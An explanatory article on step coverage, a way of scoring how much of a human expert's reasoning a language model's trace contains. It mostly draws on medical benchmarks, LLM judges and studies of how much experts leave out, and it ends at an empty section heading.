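# Evaluating whether AI-generated reasoning traces cover the steps that human experts take

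## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to cover an expert's steps?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, such as what a patient's symptoms suggest, which legal rule applies, or what a calculation gives. These written steps are called a reasoning trace. Step coverage measures how much of an expert's reasoning the trace contains. An expert writes down the steps that a sound solution needs, and an evaluator counts how many of them appear in the trace.

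An expert's written solution to an exam question may have three steps, but a model's trace can be much longer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 traces from five models into elementary steps, most of them a sentence long. QwQ-32B averaged about 456 steps on problems from a mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 29 on debating questions. Much of that gap arises because QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, trained to work at length before answering. Traces from such models contain plans, checks, doubts and abandoned attempts as well as deductions.

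Some systems produce a more structured record, called an explanation artefact, instead of running text. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, built one such system on OpenAI's GPT-5. For a planning problem, it produces a list of factors and an influence matrix, which is a table of how strongly each factor affects every other. For a strategy problem, it produces a payoff table or a decision tree. A reader can inspect each part separately and compare it with human work. For example, if a team of specialists has listed 26 factors for the same problem, the reader can count how many of them appear in the system's list.

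### Why a correct answer is not enough

Researchers usually test a model by checking its final answers. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call this an insufficient measure of reasoning because a correct answer does not imply a correct trace.

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, for example, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) had six models diagnose rheumatoid arthritis from an Indian hospital's patient records. The best setup was right about 95% of the time, yet specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect. In one configuration, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed all ten of the patients under review correctly, but the specialists accepted only four of its ten explanations. Ten patients is a small sample and the models are old, so the 68% is a poor guide to how often correct diagnoses come with incorrect reasoning. Accuracy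 can also overstate how well a model reasons. In this data set, 85% of the patients had the disease, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 85% of the time without any reasoning.

More recent work finds fewer right answers that rest on bad arguments. Of 237 traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning. Most of these errors were harmless because they occurred in a side branch, concerned a supplementary claim, or were numerical slips that did not change the conclusion. Only two of these traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models checked one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems for defects. The panel flagged about one defect per trace even when the answer was right, and nearly five when it was wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence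 of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between accuracy and sound reasoning narrows for the best and largest models.

A trace can be free of false statements and still skip something that an expert would have considered. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that about 90% of the steps in medical traces agree with established knowledge, while completeness scores generally fall between 70% and 80%. How much an omission matters depends on the task. A model may still reach a simple diagnosis when the main clues are plain, but a treatment plan that leaves out a contraindication (a reason not to give the drug) can be unsafe. The final answer can hide such a gap. A synopsis of a study of 21 models, epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026), reports that the models were relatively good at final diagnosis but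 weak at differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

A wrong answer can also follow mostly sound steps. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the structure of a model's arguments, lists several ways this can happen. A model may make an arithmetic error in the last line, use an outdated fact in a valid argument, or reason correctly and then pick the wrong option. A grader who looks only at the answer gives all of these a zero, the same score as an incorrect blind guess.

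### The coverage fraction

Step coverage gives credit for the working itself. Write $S$ for the expert reference, the set of steps that experts consider necessary for a given question. Then

$$\text{step coverage} = \frac{\text{number of steps in } S \text{ that appear in the trace}}{\text{number of steps in } S}$$

This fraction lies between 0 and 1. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score models on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions for which ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning. A second language model, the LLM judge, receives the question, the trace and one expert step, and outputs whether the trace supports that step. A model's overall score is the average of the fractions over all questions, so a question with three expert steps counts as much as a question with ten.

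One of their cases shows how the count works. A 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever and a cough that brings up pus. An X-ray shows a new patch of consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid, on the right side. The question is which of five microorganisms is the most likely cause. The experts' reasoning has three steps:

1. The blood counts, together with the high temperature, suggest a bacterial infection.
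2. New fever, pus-producing cough and consolidation a week after admission point to hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In early hospital-acquired pneumonia in a patient who is not on a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B incorrectly chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Its trace contains step 1, that the fever and blood counts are signs of a bacterial infection, and step 2, that the hospital setting points to the organisms that cause hospital-acquired pneumonia. It then ends with the claim that *Streptococcus pneumoniae* can cause this illness and omits step 3. The trace's coverage is therefore 2/3, while the model's accuracy on the question is 0.

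The score of 2/3 distinguishes this trace from one with the wrong illness altogether, but it gives step 3, which decides between the two bacteria, the same weight as the other steps. A trace that named the right organism but skipped the remark about blood counts would also have scored 2/3. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) addresses this by grading completeness from 1 to 5 and separating critical from supporting steps. A response that misses only supporting steps can get a 3 or better, while a response that misses one critical step gets a 2 if the gap changes the conclusion, as the pneumonia trace presumably would.

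A coverage score depends on how many steps are counted as necessary, as well as on how many the trace covers. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version of their evaluation in which the judge estimated how many steps each question needed without seeing the experts' steps. Both versions report the fraction of "necessary steps" covered, but the same traces from the medical model Med42-70B scored 0.482 against the experts' steps and 0.823 against the judge's estimate.

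### Coverage, precision, completeness and format

Step precision is the share of the steps in the model's trace that match the expert reference or, in some papers, the share that are correct. The pneumonia trace divides naturally into four steps: the symptoms indicate pneumonia, the fever and blood counts suggest bacteria, the hospital setting narrows the possible causes, and *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fits. The two middle steps match the reference and the last does not. The first restates evidence that the experts included in their own step 2, so precision is 2/4 or 3/4 depending on whether the evaluator counts it as a match. A model that lists as many considerations as it can will tend to gain coverage and lose precision, so a coverage score can mislead without a precision score.

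Component completeness is the share of the parts required by a method or template that the output contains. Pehlke and Jansen's planning system follows Frederic Vester's Sensitivity Model, a nine-step method for analysing complex systems that runs from describing the system to evaluating strategies. They chose not to implement two steps, partial scenarios and simulation, so an analysis from their system can be at most 7/9 complete by this measure. An evaluator can calculate this share from the template alone, without an expert's solution, and the quality of the parts doesn't affect it.

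Format compliance is narrower still. It means that the output follows the prescribed form. In the same system, each cell of the influence matrix must hold a strength of 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a sign for the direction of the effect. A cell that reads "strong" breaks the format, but a cell that holds a 3 complies even if every specialist would put a 0 there.

Papers do not give these quantities distinct names, and "completeness" is the most ambiguous term. Pehlke and Jansen ran their system 100 times on a logistics problem that a Swedish institute had already analysed. An LLM judge gave the runs an average of 10.87 points out of 12 for "variable completeness", or about 91%, but on average the runs matched only 55.5% of the 26 factors in the Swedish study. The judge graded each analysis on its own merits rather than on its overlap with the human one, so only the 55.5% measures coverage of an expert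 reference. Jiang and colleagues grade completeness from 1 to 5, and *Reasoning4Sciences* expresses it as a percentage.

The meaning of "coverage" also varies. C2-Faith, a benchmark described by Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a judge detects that part of a trace has been deleted. The result measures the judge's performance, not how much expert reasoning a model produced. Two coverage figures are comparable only if they count the same things out of the same total.

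### What coverage leaves unmeasured

Lee and Hockenmaier's survey sorts the many criteria that researchers apply to traces into four groups.

- **Factuality** is whether the information in a step agrees with reliable sources, including the question itself. If a document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 and the trace has 1789, the step fails.
- **Validity** is whether a step is free of logical error: it follows from earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them, and any calculation in it is right.
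- **Coherence** is whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if the 42 came from nowhere.
- **Utility** is whether a step helps to reach the correct final answer. In its narrow form, which the survey calls progress, this means that the step belongs to a known correct solution. In its broader form it is an estimate of how likely the solution is to succeed from that point on.

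Step coverage is closest to progress, since both compare a trace with a known solution. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 5, 7, 6 and 4, and the known solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. If a model writes only "5 + 7 = 12", its one step is useful and belongs to the solution, but its coverage is 1/3. Progress, like step precision, judges the steps that the model wrote, whereas coverage also accounts for the steps it left out. None of the four criteria directly measures omissions. Coherence comes nearest to doing so, since a missing step sometimes leaves a later one without support, but it isn't affected by an omission that no later step depends on.

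Coverage, in turn, is weak evidence about the other criteria. In a step that received full credit, the pneumonia trace makes a factual error by describing a white-cell count of 8,900 per cubic millimetre as slightly elevated, although the usual adult range runs to about 11,000. A trace may also contain every expert step and still be invalid because its conclusion does not follow from them. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that shuffling the steps of a good trace is an easy way to make it incoherent. A method that looks for each expert step separately, anywhere in the text, should still give the shuffled version much the same coverage score. A high score also does not establish that a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

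Jiang and colleagues therefore grade completeness separately from validity, coherence and efficiency (how little of the text is redundant), and they put factual accuracy in a separate domain. This way, a response can score well for what it states and poorly for what it leaves out, a difference that a single score for "reasoning quality" would blur. They have not yet tested whether different raters would agree on the grades.

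## Where do the expert steps come from, and how complete are they?

An expert reference can come from four sources. Experts can write out the steps for a test. Researchers can extract steps from documents that professionals wrote for another purpose, such as medical case reports or court judgments. Researchers can also ask experts for general criteria, such as the signs that matter in judging a patient's risk, instead of a solution to each question. Or they can record experts thinking aloud as they work.

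Steps written for the purpose fit the question closely, but experts must spend time on every question. Extracting steps from documents is practical for thousands of cases, though the reference then lacks whatever the documents omit. Criteria work for every question of the same type, but a list of criteria does not show which ones a particular question calls for. Recordings of experts talking through a problem come closest to reasoning as it happens, but they are slow to transcribe, and even an expert who talks constantly leaves a good deal unsaid.

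### Steps written for the test

MedThink-Bench, the source of the pneumonia question, has a reference of the first kind. Zhou and colleagues gathered questions from ten existing medical data sets and removed duplicates and questions that relied on images. Medical experts then picked 500 that needed several steps of reasoning. Two physicians independently annotated each question, and where they disagreed, a third made the final annotation.

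This procedure guards against one doctor's slip or eccentric view. It also produces a single line of reasoning for each question, so a model that reaches the answer by another sound route can lose credit. The questions came with their correct answers, and steps written towards a known answer are likely to be tidier than the reasoning of a doctor who does not yet know it. Zhou and colleagues say the expense of expert annotation kept their data set small, which makes it useful for testing models but not for training them.

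### Steps extracted from case reports

A case report is an article in which doctors describe one patient, often someone with a rare or puzzling disease, and explain how they arrived at the diagnosis. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, started with 98,994 open-access case reports from 2005 to 2025 and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. They kept the 28,313 reports that contained the word "differential", a sign that the authors had discussed other possible diagnoses.
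2. OpenAI's o4-mini turned each report into a case summary, a numbered list of reasons and a final diagnosis. It also graded the reports. The team dropped those that presented the patient poorly, discussed fewer than two alternatives or gave no final diagnosis, which left 19,428.
3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each converted case with the original article and flagged invented details, summaries that gave away the diagnosis, and other faults. Without the flagged cases, 14,489 remained.

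The team set aside 897 cases with especially clear reasoning for testing models. Four board-certified physicians then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found no invented details in 98% of the cases. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the article and could reasonably be inferred from the summary, and in 93% the reasoning steps were faithful to the article and clinically relevant. These checks covered only what the converted cases contain, not whether o4-mini overlooked reasoning in the article, so the 93% is evidence about the precision of the reference but not its completeness.

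Zhou and colleagues criticise this data set for treating reasoning generated by a language model as the truth. The criticism is only partly fair, because the content came from clinicians and o4-mini had to support each reason with a quotation from the article. However, the model selected the passages that counted as reasons and divided them into separate reasons.

Its instructions also determined what kind of step the reference would hold. They told it to include every alternative diagnosis in the article, along with the grounds for considering and excluding it. In one case, a patient who had received a new liver because of Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body, developed psychosis. The final diagnosis was schizophrenia, and the reference has three reasons:

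- Tests showed no build-up of copper, so the Wilson disease had not returned.
- The level of tacrolimus, a drug against organ rejection, had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell.
- The doctors found no sign of drug use or of another illness that could explain the symptoms.

Each reason eliminates a rival diagnosis. None of them describes the behaviour that pointed to schizophrenia.

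Some references also contain reasoning that a model could not have carried out from the case summary. In one example, a 47-year-old woman has sebaceous carcinoma of the breast, a cancer whose cells resemble those of the skin's oil glands. The two reference steps explain how to tell it from two other cancers by its cell structure and reaction to a stain. The case summary stops when the patient chooses to have the breast removed, and its biopsy result covers neither feature. A model could name the two other cancers but would have no evidence for excluding them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some cases remain in which the diagnosis depends on missing information.

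Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built MedR-Bench in a similar way. They started with 3,817 case reports from July 2024 onwards, so that the tested models would probably not have seen them in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o discarded reports unrelated to diagnosis or treatment and reorganised the rest into a patient summary, a reasoning process and an outcome. The resulting benchmark has 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. In the treatment cases, the reasoning covers the goals of treatment and the reasons for choosing it.

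GPT-4o also divided the reasoning into steps and judged whether each step appeared in a model's trace. No later stage would restore anything it left out when it first summarised the report. Qiu and colleagues warn that the conversion may have introduced errors, and they describe human checks of the scoring but not of the conversion.

### Criteria instead of steps

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one list of expert criteria for each type of task instead of a separate set of steps for each question. It covers seven tasks: estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter, classifying supernovae and similar objects, rating politeness, identifying emotions in online comments, finding safe places to cut in gallbladder surgery, predicting cardiac arrest, and predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

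For each task, OpenAI's o3 first surveyed the literature and drafted a list of criteria with citations. One expert in the field then removed criteria that were wrong or irrelevant, added missing ones, and revised the list until it reflected what colleagues would accept. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression and death more likely. The team started with a literature survey so that the list would not depend too heavily on one person's opinion. An expert editing a draft may still find it easier to remove a wrong criterion than to notice a missing one. Havaldar and colleagues say several experts per field would have been better.

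To score an explanation, GPT-4o splits it into atomic claims, each of which states a single fact and makes sense on its own. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average, 72% of claims survive this filter. GPT-4o then matches each surviving claim to the closest criterion and gives it 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. Discarded claims also get 0. If an explanation has $n$ claims with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, then

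$$\text{expert alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis because the patient is 37, has raised glucose, has low blood pressure and looks distressed. Low blood pressure is one of the experts' criteria, so that claim gets 1. The claim about age gets 0.5 because age is relevant but 37 is well below 65. If the other two claims match none of the criteria, the score is 1.5/4, or 0.375. An explanation that mentioned only low blood pressure would score 1 even though it ignored every other criterion. Expert alignment is therefore closer to step precision than to step coverage.

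Havaldar and colleagues measured how evenly GPT-4o used the criteria across each data set. Their measure was Shannon entropy, which is highest when every criterion appears equally often. They did not measure coverage for single questions, because a good explanation usually needs only three to five of the criteria.

They tested GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models, on 100 examples per task. Average alignment ranged from 0.211 on gallbladder surgery to 0.726 on supernovae, and prompting the models to reason step by step or question themselves did not reliably raise it. Alignment was only weakly linked to correct answers overall. GPT-4o's explanations for supernovae had the highest alignment of all, but this was one of the tasks on which it performed poorly and used the criteria least evenly. A model can therefore get a high alignment score by repeatedly using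 a few of the experts' criteria.

### How much do experts leave out?

All of these references assume that experts can put their reasoning into words, an assumption psychologists have long studied. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that what people say about their thinking can be treated as data if the researchers can explain how people produce those reports. On their account, people who think aloud report what they are attending to in short-term memory, the small amount of information the mind holds at any moment. In protocol analysis, the method that grew out of this work, a participant talks while doing a task, and researchers transcribe the talk, divide it into segments and classify them.

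*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) distinguishes between asking participants to think aloud and asking them to describe or explain their thinking. Explaining requires people to select, order and justify their thoughts for a listener, which may change the thoughts. By this distinction, the steps in MedThink-Bench and the discussions in case reports are explanations. None of the three medical references uses recordings of doctors thinking aloud.

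The timing of verbal reports also matters. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people produced more segments when they spoke during a decision than when they reported on it afterwards. What they said during the decision also gave more insight into its steps.

Talking during a task could disturb the thinking that researchers want to observe. Ericsson and Simon proposed that thinking aloud leaves accuracy unchanged, and the meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* examines this claim. *Tell Us What You Really Think* supports it for one test of verbal puzzles with tempting wrong answers, where people who thought aloud did as well as a control group. On some other tasks, thinking aloud slows people down or changes their accuracy.

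A more serious limit of an expert reference is that people can report only what they attend to. After years of practice, experts perform many steps without conscious attention, so those steps never reach the transcript. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly structured interviews, for recovering these missing steps. An interviewer asks an expert about the goal of a task, each action, each decision and the conditions that favour one option over another. Richard Clark, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, and his colleagues have used such interviews to estimate how much surgeons leave out.

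Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons, all recognised as outstanding teachers, as they taught colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. The researchers told them to think aloud and to describe steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory, and an interviewer who had reviewed the videos asked probing questions. The interviews yielded a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decision points. The researchers compared both lists with what each surgeon had said while teaching:

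| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an account of how to do them | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even surgeon A left out 57% of the decisions. The figures come from three surgeons at one institution and one interviewer, and there was no independent list of steps to check theirs against. If all three surgeons also forgot a step in their interviews, it is missing from the checklist, and they omitted more than the table shows. The table may also overstate omissions, because a probing question can draw out a textbook step that the surgeon does not use.

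A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a larger group to build the list. Three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and three more surgeons gave interviews to help establish the full set of steps. While teaching, the experts omitted on average 10 of 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of 27 actions and 3.6 of 5 decisions. In their own interviews, they described 20 of the 46 items from memory and 31 with prompting, so one expert's prompted account still lacked about a third of the list.

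Combining several experts' accounts is one way to fill such gaps. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six surgeons separately about the same operation. Each surgeon corrected the document drawn from their own interview. The researchers then merged the six documents and had all six surgeons correct the result. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual course or to one based on the merged document. The new-course group scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical test, against 15.14 for the others. The difference suggests the recovered steps are useful, but the marking checklist came from the same document as the new course, which favoured the group that had studied it.

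In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of getting experts to describe a procedure. Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert a temporary tube that carries blood through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four described it from memory, five used instruments and visual aids, and one had a cognitive task analysis interview. The surgeons who relied on memory alone omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, while the interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the other methods. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that surgeon's ability.

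Yates, Feldon and Clark's course description, *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, puts the share of decisions that experts generally omit from their accounts at about 70%. The surgical results are similar: the three colonoscopy surgeons omitted 65% on average, and the cricothyrotomy experts omitted about 73%. But these studies are small, come from overlapping groups of researchers and concern manual procedures. Diagnosis probably depends more on thoughts that a doctor could put into words, and writers have time to revise. So the 70% figure is not an estimate of how much is missing from a medical reference. The studies do show that capable experts can leave out a lot even when they try to give a full account, and that they omit decisions more often than actions.

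### Case reports are retrospective and selective

Doctors usually know the diagnosis by the time they write a case report, and they choose patients whose cases are instructive. They can easily leave out suspicions that led nowhere and choices that seemed too routine to mention.

Qiu and colleagues encountered one such gap in the part of their benchmark that evaluates how models decide which tests a patient needs. Case reports rarely explain why the doctors chose particular tests, so the researchers could compare the model's list of tests with the report's but could not calculate the completeness of the reasoning behind the model's choices.

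Wu and colleagues note that their cases also differ from practice in presenting the patient at a single moment, whereas a doctor revises the possible diagnoses as test results arrive and treatments succeed or fail. They calculate only recall, their name for step coverage, and not precision, because a report may not list all of its authors' reasons, and a reason found only in the model's trace may still be sound. They advise readers to treat the score as agreement with the reasoning that a wide range of clinicians recorded, not as a comparison with a single gold standard.

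An incomplete reference also makes coverage itself uncertain. Suppose that a reference contains a share $c$ of the steps a case really needs, and that a trace covers a share $k$ of the reference. The trace then contains at least $kc$ of the needed steps. It may also contain any number of the steps that the reference lacks, so

$$kc \;\le\; \text{true coverage} \;\le\; kc + (1 - c)$$

DeepSeek-R1's traces, for instance, covered 64% of the reasons in Wu and colleagues' test cases. If the reports recorded half of the reasoning that the cases needed ($c = 0.5$), its true coverage could be anywhere from 32% to 82%. Half is only an example, because nobody has measured $c$ for case reports. The width of the range is $1 - c$, so narrowing it requires a more complete reference rather than a better judge.

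### How the size of a step changes the score

Even a complete reference has no natural division into steps, so the same trace can get different scores depending on how experts divide the same reasoning. The pneumonia trace in the previous section covered two of three expert steps. The second step combines several inferences: fever and a pus-producing cough suggest a chest infection, the X-ray indicates pneumonia, and a week in hospital makes it hospital-acquired. If the physicians had listed these separately, the trace would have covered four of five steps and scored 0.80. If they had instead split the missing third step in two, it would have covered two of four and scored 0.50.

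Splitting a step into smaller ones raises the score if the trace contains that step and lowers it if it doesn't. Large steps are also harder to score, because a judge who must answer yes or no has to decide how to count a step that is only partly present.

The amount of detail required for each step can also change the ranking. In the colonoscopy study, when Sullivan and colleagues gave credit for mentioning a step, surgeon C scored 50% and surgeon B scored 46%. When they required an explanation of how to do the step, surgeon B scored 30% and surgeon C scored 26%. The ranking of two language models could reverse in the same way if one tends to name considerations and the other tends to explain them.

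A list's purpose also affects the size of its steps. The 2014 study of cricothyrotomy used a list of 46 items, while Campbell and colleagues marked their students on the same operation with a 17-step checklist. The longer list includes background knowledge and the shorter one includes only actions an examiner can observe, so neither number is the true count of steps in the operation.

The medical references differ in a similar way. A step in MedThink-Bench is typically an inference towards the answer, while a step in MedCaseReasoning is usually a rival diagnosis and the evidence against it. In the pneumonia question, a trace would get no credit for ruling out the other four bacteria, because the experts' three steps do not mention them. Under Wu and colleagues' instructions, those exclusions could have made up most of the reference.

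Each decision about a step matters more when the list is short. The 33 MedCaseReasoning cases whose scoring a physician checked contained 89 reference reasons, or about 2.7 per case. A model that misses one reason in a typical case therefore loses more than a third of the available credit.

Letting the judge choose the steps does not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the gap between the best and worst of their twelve models shrank from 0.29 to 0.08, and the top model changed from Google's MedGemma-27B to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

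## How is a model's trace matched against the expert's steps?

To score a trace against an expert reference, an evaluator splits the trace into units, compares them with each expert step, decides which ones match, and turns the matches into scores. Measuring step coverage does not require splitting the trace if an LLM judge looks for each expert step in the whole trace, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues. Measuring step precision does, because its denominator is the number of steps the model wrote.

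The evaluator also has to choose which text to score. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 first writes a long thinking text and then an answer, which may contain a second, tidier account of the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues scored the thinking text and the account in the answer separately, and used the latter for their main comparisons with other models.

### Splitting the trace into units

The simplest way to split a trace into units is to cut at every full stop or every blank line. According to *Reasoning Jury*, the vast majority of published work cuts at blank lines. This kind of rule takes little compute and always gives the same result on the same text. However, a model's layout depends on its training texts, so the same rule can produce units of inconsistent size, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains models to judge reasoning steps, also notes that an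 explanation can end up in one unit and its equation in the next.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which repeats an earlier study on predicting when a model's answers are reliable, lost data to a small mismatch between its instructions and its rule for splitting traces. The instructions told each model to put every step on its own line, but the rule split traces only at blank lines, so a trace that followed the instructions exactly counted as a single unit. The analysis excluded any trace with fewer than two units, which removed between 0% and 14% of the problems, depending on the model. A Mistral model lost the most, 185 of 1,319.

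*Reasoning Jury* splits a trace only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. This stricter rule keeps more code and algebra in one piece. A language model can also do the splitting, but it may split the same trace differently on a second run or change the wording as it copies. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) try to limit both problems by instructing their judge to copy the text character for character and keep the trace's own numbering, bullets or paragraphs where these mark steps. Otherwise, the judge splits the trace where the reasoning moves from one action to the next.

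A splitter can also merge two similar remarks, and then a later stage can't count the second as a repetition. The instructions in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, therefore tell the splitter to keep every repeated idea, check and hesitation as a separate unit.

*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping long reasoning early, reviewed the methods in use and found that researchers have not agreed on what a reasoning step is. The definition used affects precision more than coverage. The lower precision figure for the pneumonia trace, 2/4, came from counting its four paragraphs as steps. If its seven sentences are counted instead, precision is 3/7, or 0.43, because the two matching paragraphs contain three sentences. Coverage is 2/3 either way.

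### Word overlap, embeddings and entailment

The oldest automatic way to compare a trace with a reference is to count shared words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in the model's text also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L, a measure from summarisation research, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

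Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a model's step means the same thing as the expert's. Suppose the expert step is "Staphylococcus aureus is the most common cause". A model that writes "Streptococcus pneumoniae is the most common cause" names the wrong bacterium but matches five of the expert's seven words in order, or 71%. A model that writes "the usual culprit is S. aureus" is right but matches only one word in order, or 14%.

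Embeddings reduce this dependence on wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Evaluators usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for very similar texts. They then choose a threshold $\tau$. If $E(s)$ is the embedding of expert step $s$ and $E(u)$ is the embedding of a unit $u$ in the trace, the step counts as covered when

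$$\max_{u}\ \cos\big(E(s), E(u)\big) \ge \tau$$

The threshold largely determines the score. If the closest matches for five expert steps have similarities of 0.91, 0.84, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.52, coverage is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.8 and 0.80 with a threshold of 0.7. The method gives no reason to prefer either value, so an evaluator has to set the threshold by comparing its results with human decisions. Embeddings also tend to place sentences on the same subject close together even when they disagree, so the sentence with the wrong bacterium may still count as a match.

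BERTScore applies the same idea to individual words and averages the similarities instead of using a threshold. On MedThink-Bench, all twelve models scored between 0.554 and 0.630, and Med42-70B scored highest even though the experts rated its reasoning lowest. Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrow range to models' tendency to repeat the question's details and write plausible rationales without accurate reasoning.

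Entailment models address disagreement more directly. They process two texts together and estimate whether the second follows from the first. Lee and Hockenmaier describe how evaluators use these models to check a step against the question or earlier steps. To measure coverage, an evaluator can put the trace first and the expert step second. The order matters because "the patient has bacterial pneumonia" implies "the patient has an infection", but not the reverse. If the evaluator swapped the texts, a vague trace could get credit for a specific expert step.

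Even with the trace as the premise and the expert's step as the hypothesis, a trace can entail a step it doesn't state. For example, it may list symptoms that together imply a diagnosis without naming the diagnosis. An entailment model trained on everyday sentences may also miss an inference that depends on medical knowledge.

Two projects used these ideas before LLM judges became common. EntailmentBank, a 2021 data set by Dalvi and colleagues, arranged explanations as trees in which each conclusion follows from the statements below it, so that evaluators could compare a model's tree with a human one. Such trees can require steps that most people would skip. For example, Lee and Hockenmaier note that EntailmentBank's annotators marked as necessary the statement that a part of a thing is present in that thing, while a later data set's annotators did not. ROSCOE, a set of measures by Golovneva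 and colleagues, used embeddings and entailment models to score reasoning in ordinary text. Recent coverage benchmarks mostly use LLM judges instead.

### Asking a judge about one expert step at a time

For MedThink-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judges whether the model's trace covers each expert step, one step at a time. An LLM judge can recognise a paraphrase, apply some medical knowledge and follow a claim that runs over several sentences. Judging the steps separately also produces a verdict on each one that a doctor can check.

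Using an LLM judge to match steps is slower than using text-similarity measures but much faster than using human experts. Text-similarity measures took Zhou and colleagues 9 minutes on average, an LLM judge about five hours, and human experts about 62 hours.

The main danger is false credit, where the judge marks a missing step as present. Zhou and colleagues had ten different models judge the same traces from Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger judges gave average coverage scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while the three small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, gave scores between 0.704 and 0.891. Because the traces were identical, the gap comes from the judges, and the small ones were probably accepting steps that the traces did not contain. The wording of the instructions mattered much less, with five versions of the same meaning giving scores from 0.538 to 0.567.

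Some false credit may come from how the question is worded. Zhou and colleagues ask the judge whether the trace supports a step, and a trace can support or imply a step without stating it. In a long trace, the model may also raise an idea and later reject it, and a judge looking only for the idea could count it as covered. Asking about each step separately also ignores their order. *M3CoTBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about medical images, finds this weakness in many existing measures.

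### Precision and F1

Many benchmarks report precision alongside coverage, but they differ on which of the model's steps count towards precision. *THINK-Bench* (2025), which tests whether reasoning models think efficiently, counts a step only if it matches the reference, while *M3CoTBench* counts any correct step. *VCR-Bench* (2025), a test of reasoning about videos, divides the number of correct steps by the total number of correct and incorrect steps. In *MME-CoT* (2025), which tests reasoning about images, GPT-4o splits the trace and checks whether each image description and each inference is correct. A sound step that the expert did not write down lowers precision only when steps have to match the reference.

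F1 combines coverage and precision into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. If a trace covers every expert step but only 5% of its units match, the ordinary average is 0.53 and F1 is about 0.10. A model therefore can't make up for very low precision by covering every expert step.

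Long traces score badly on this measure. In *MM-THEBench* (2026), another test of models that reason about images, Qwen3-VL-235B had 58.34% coverage but 23.38% precision. Every additional step increases the denominator of precision, but only some add to the numerator, so a reasoning model's plans and checks can lower its F1 even if they are all sound. Traces could also reach high coverage without being very long, and very long traces could depart from the correct path and miss key steps.

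### The Reasoning Evaluator

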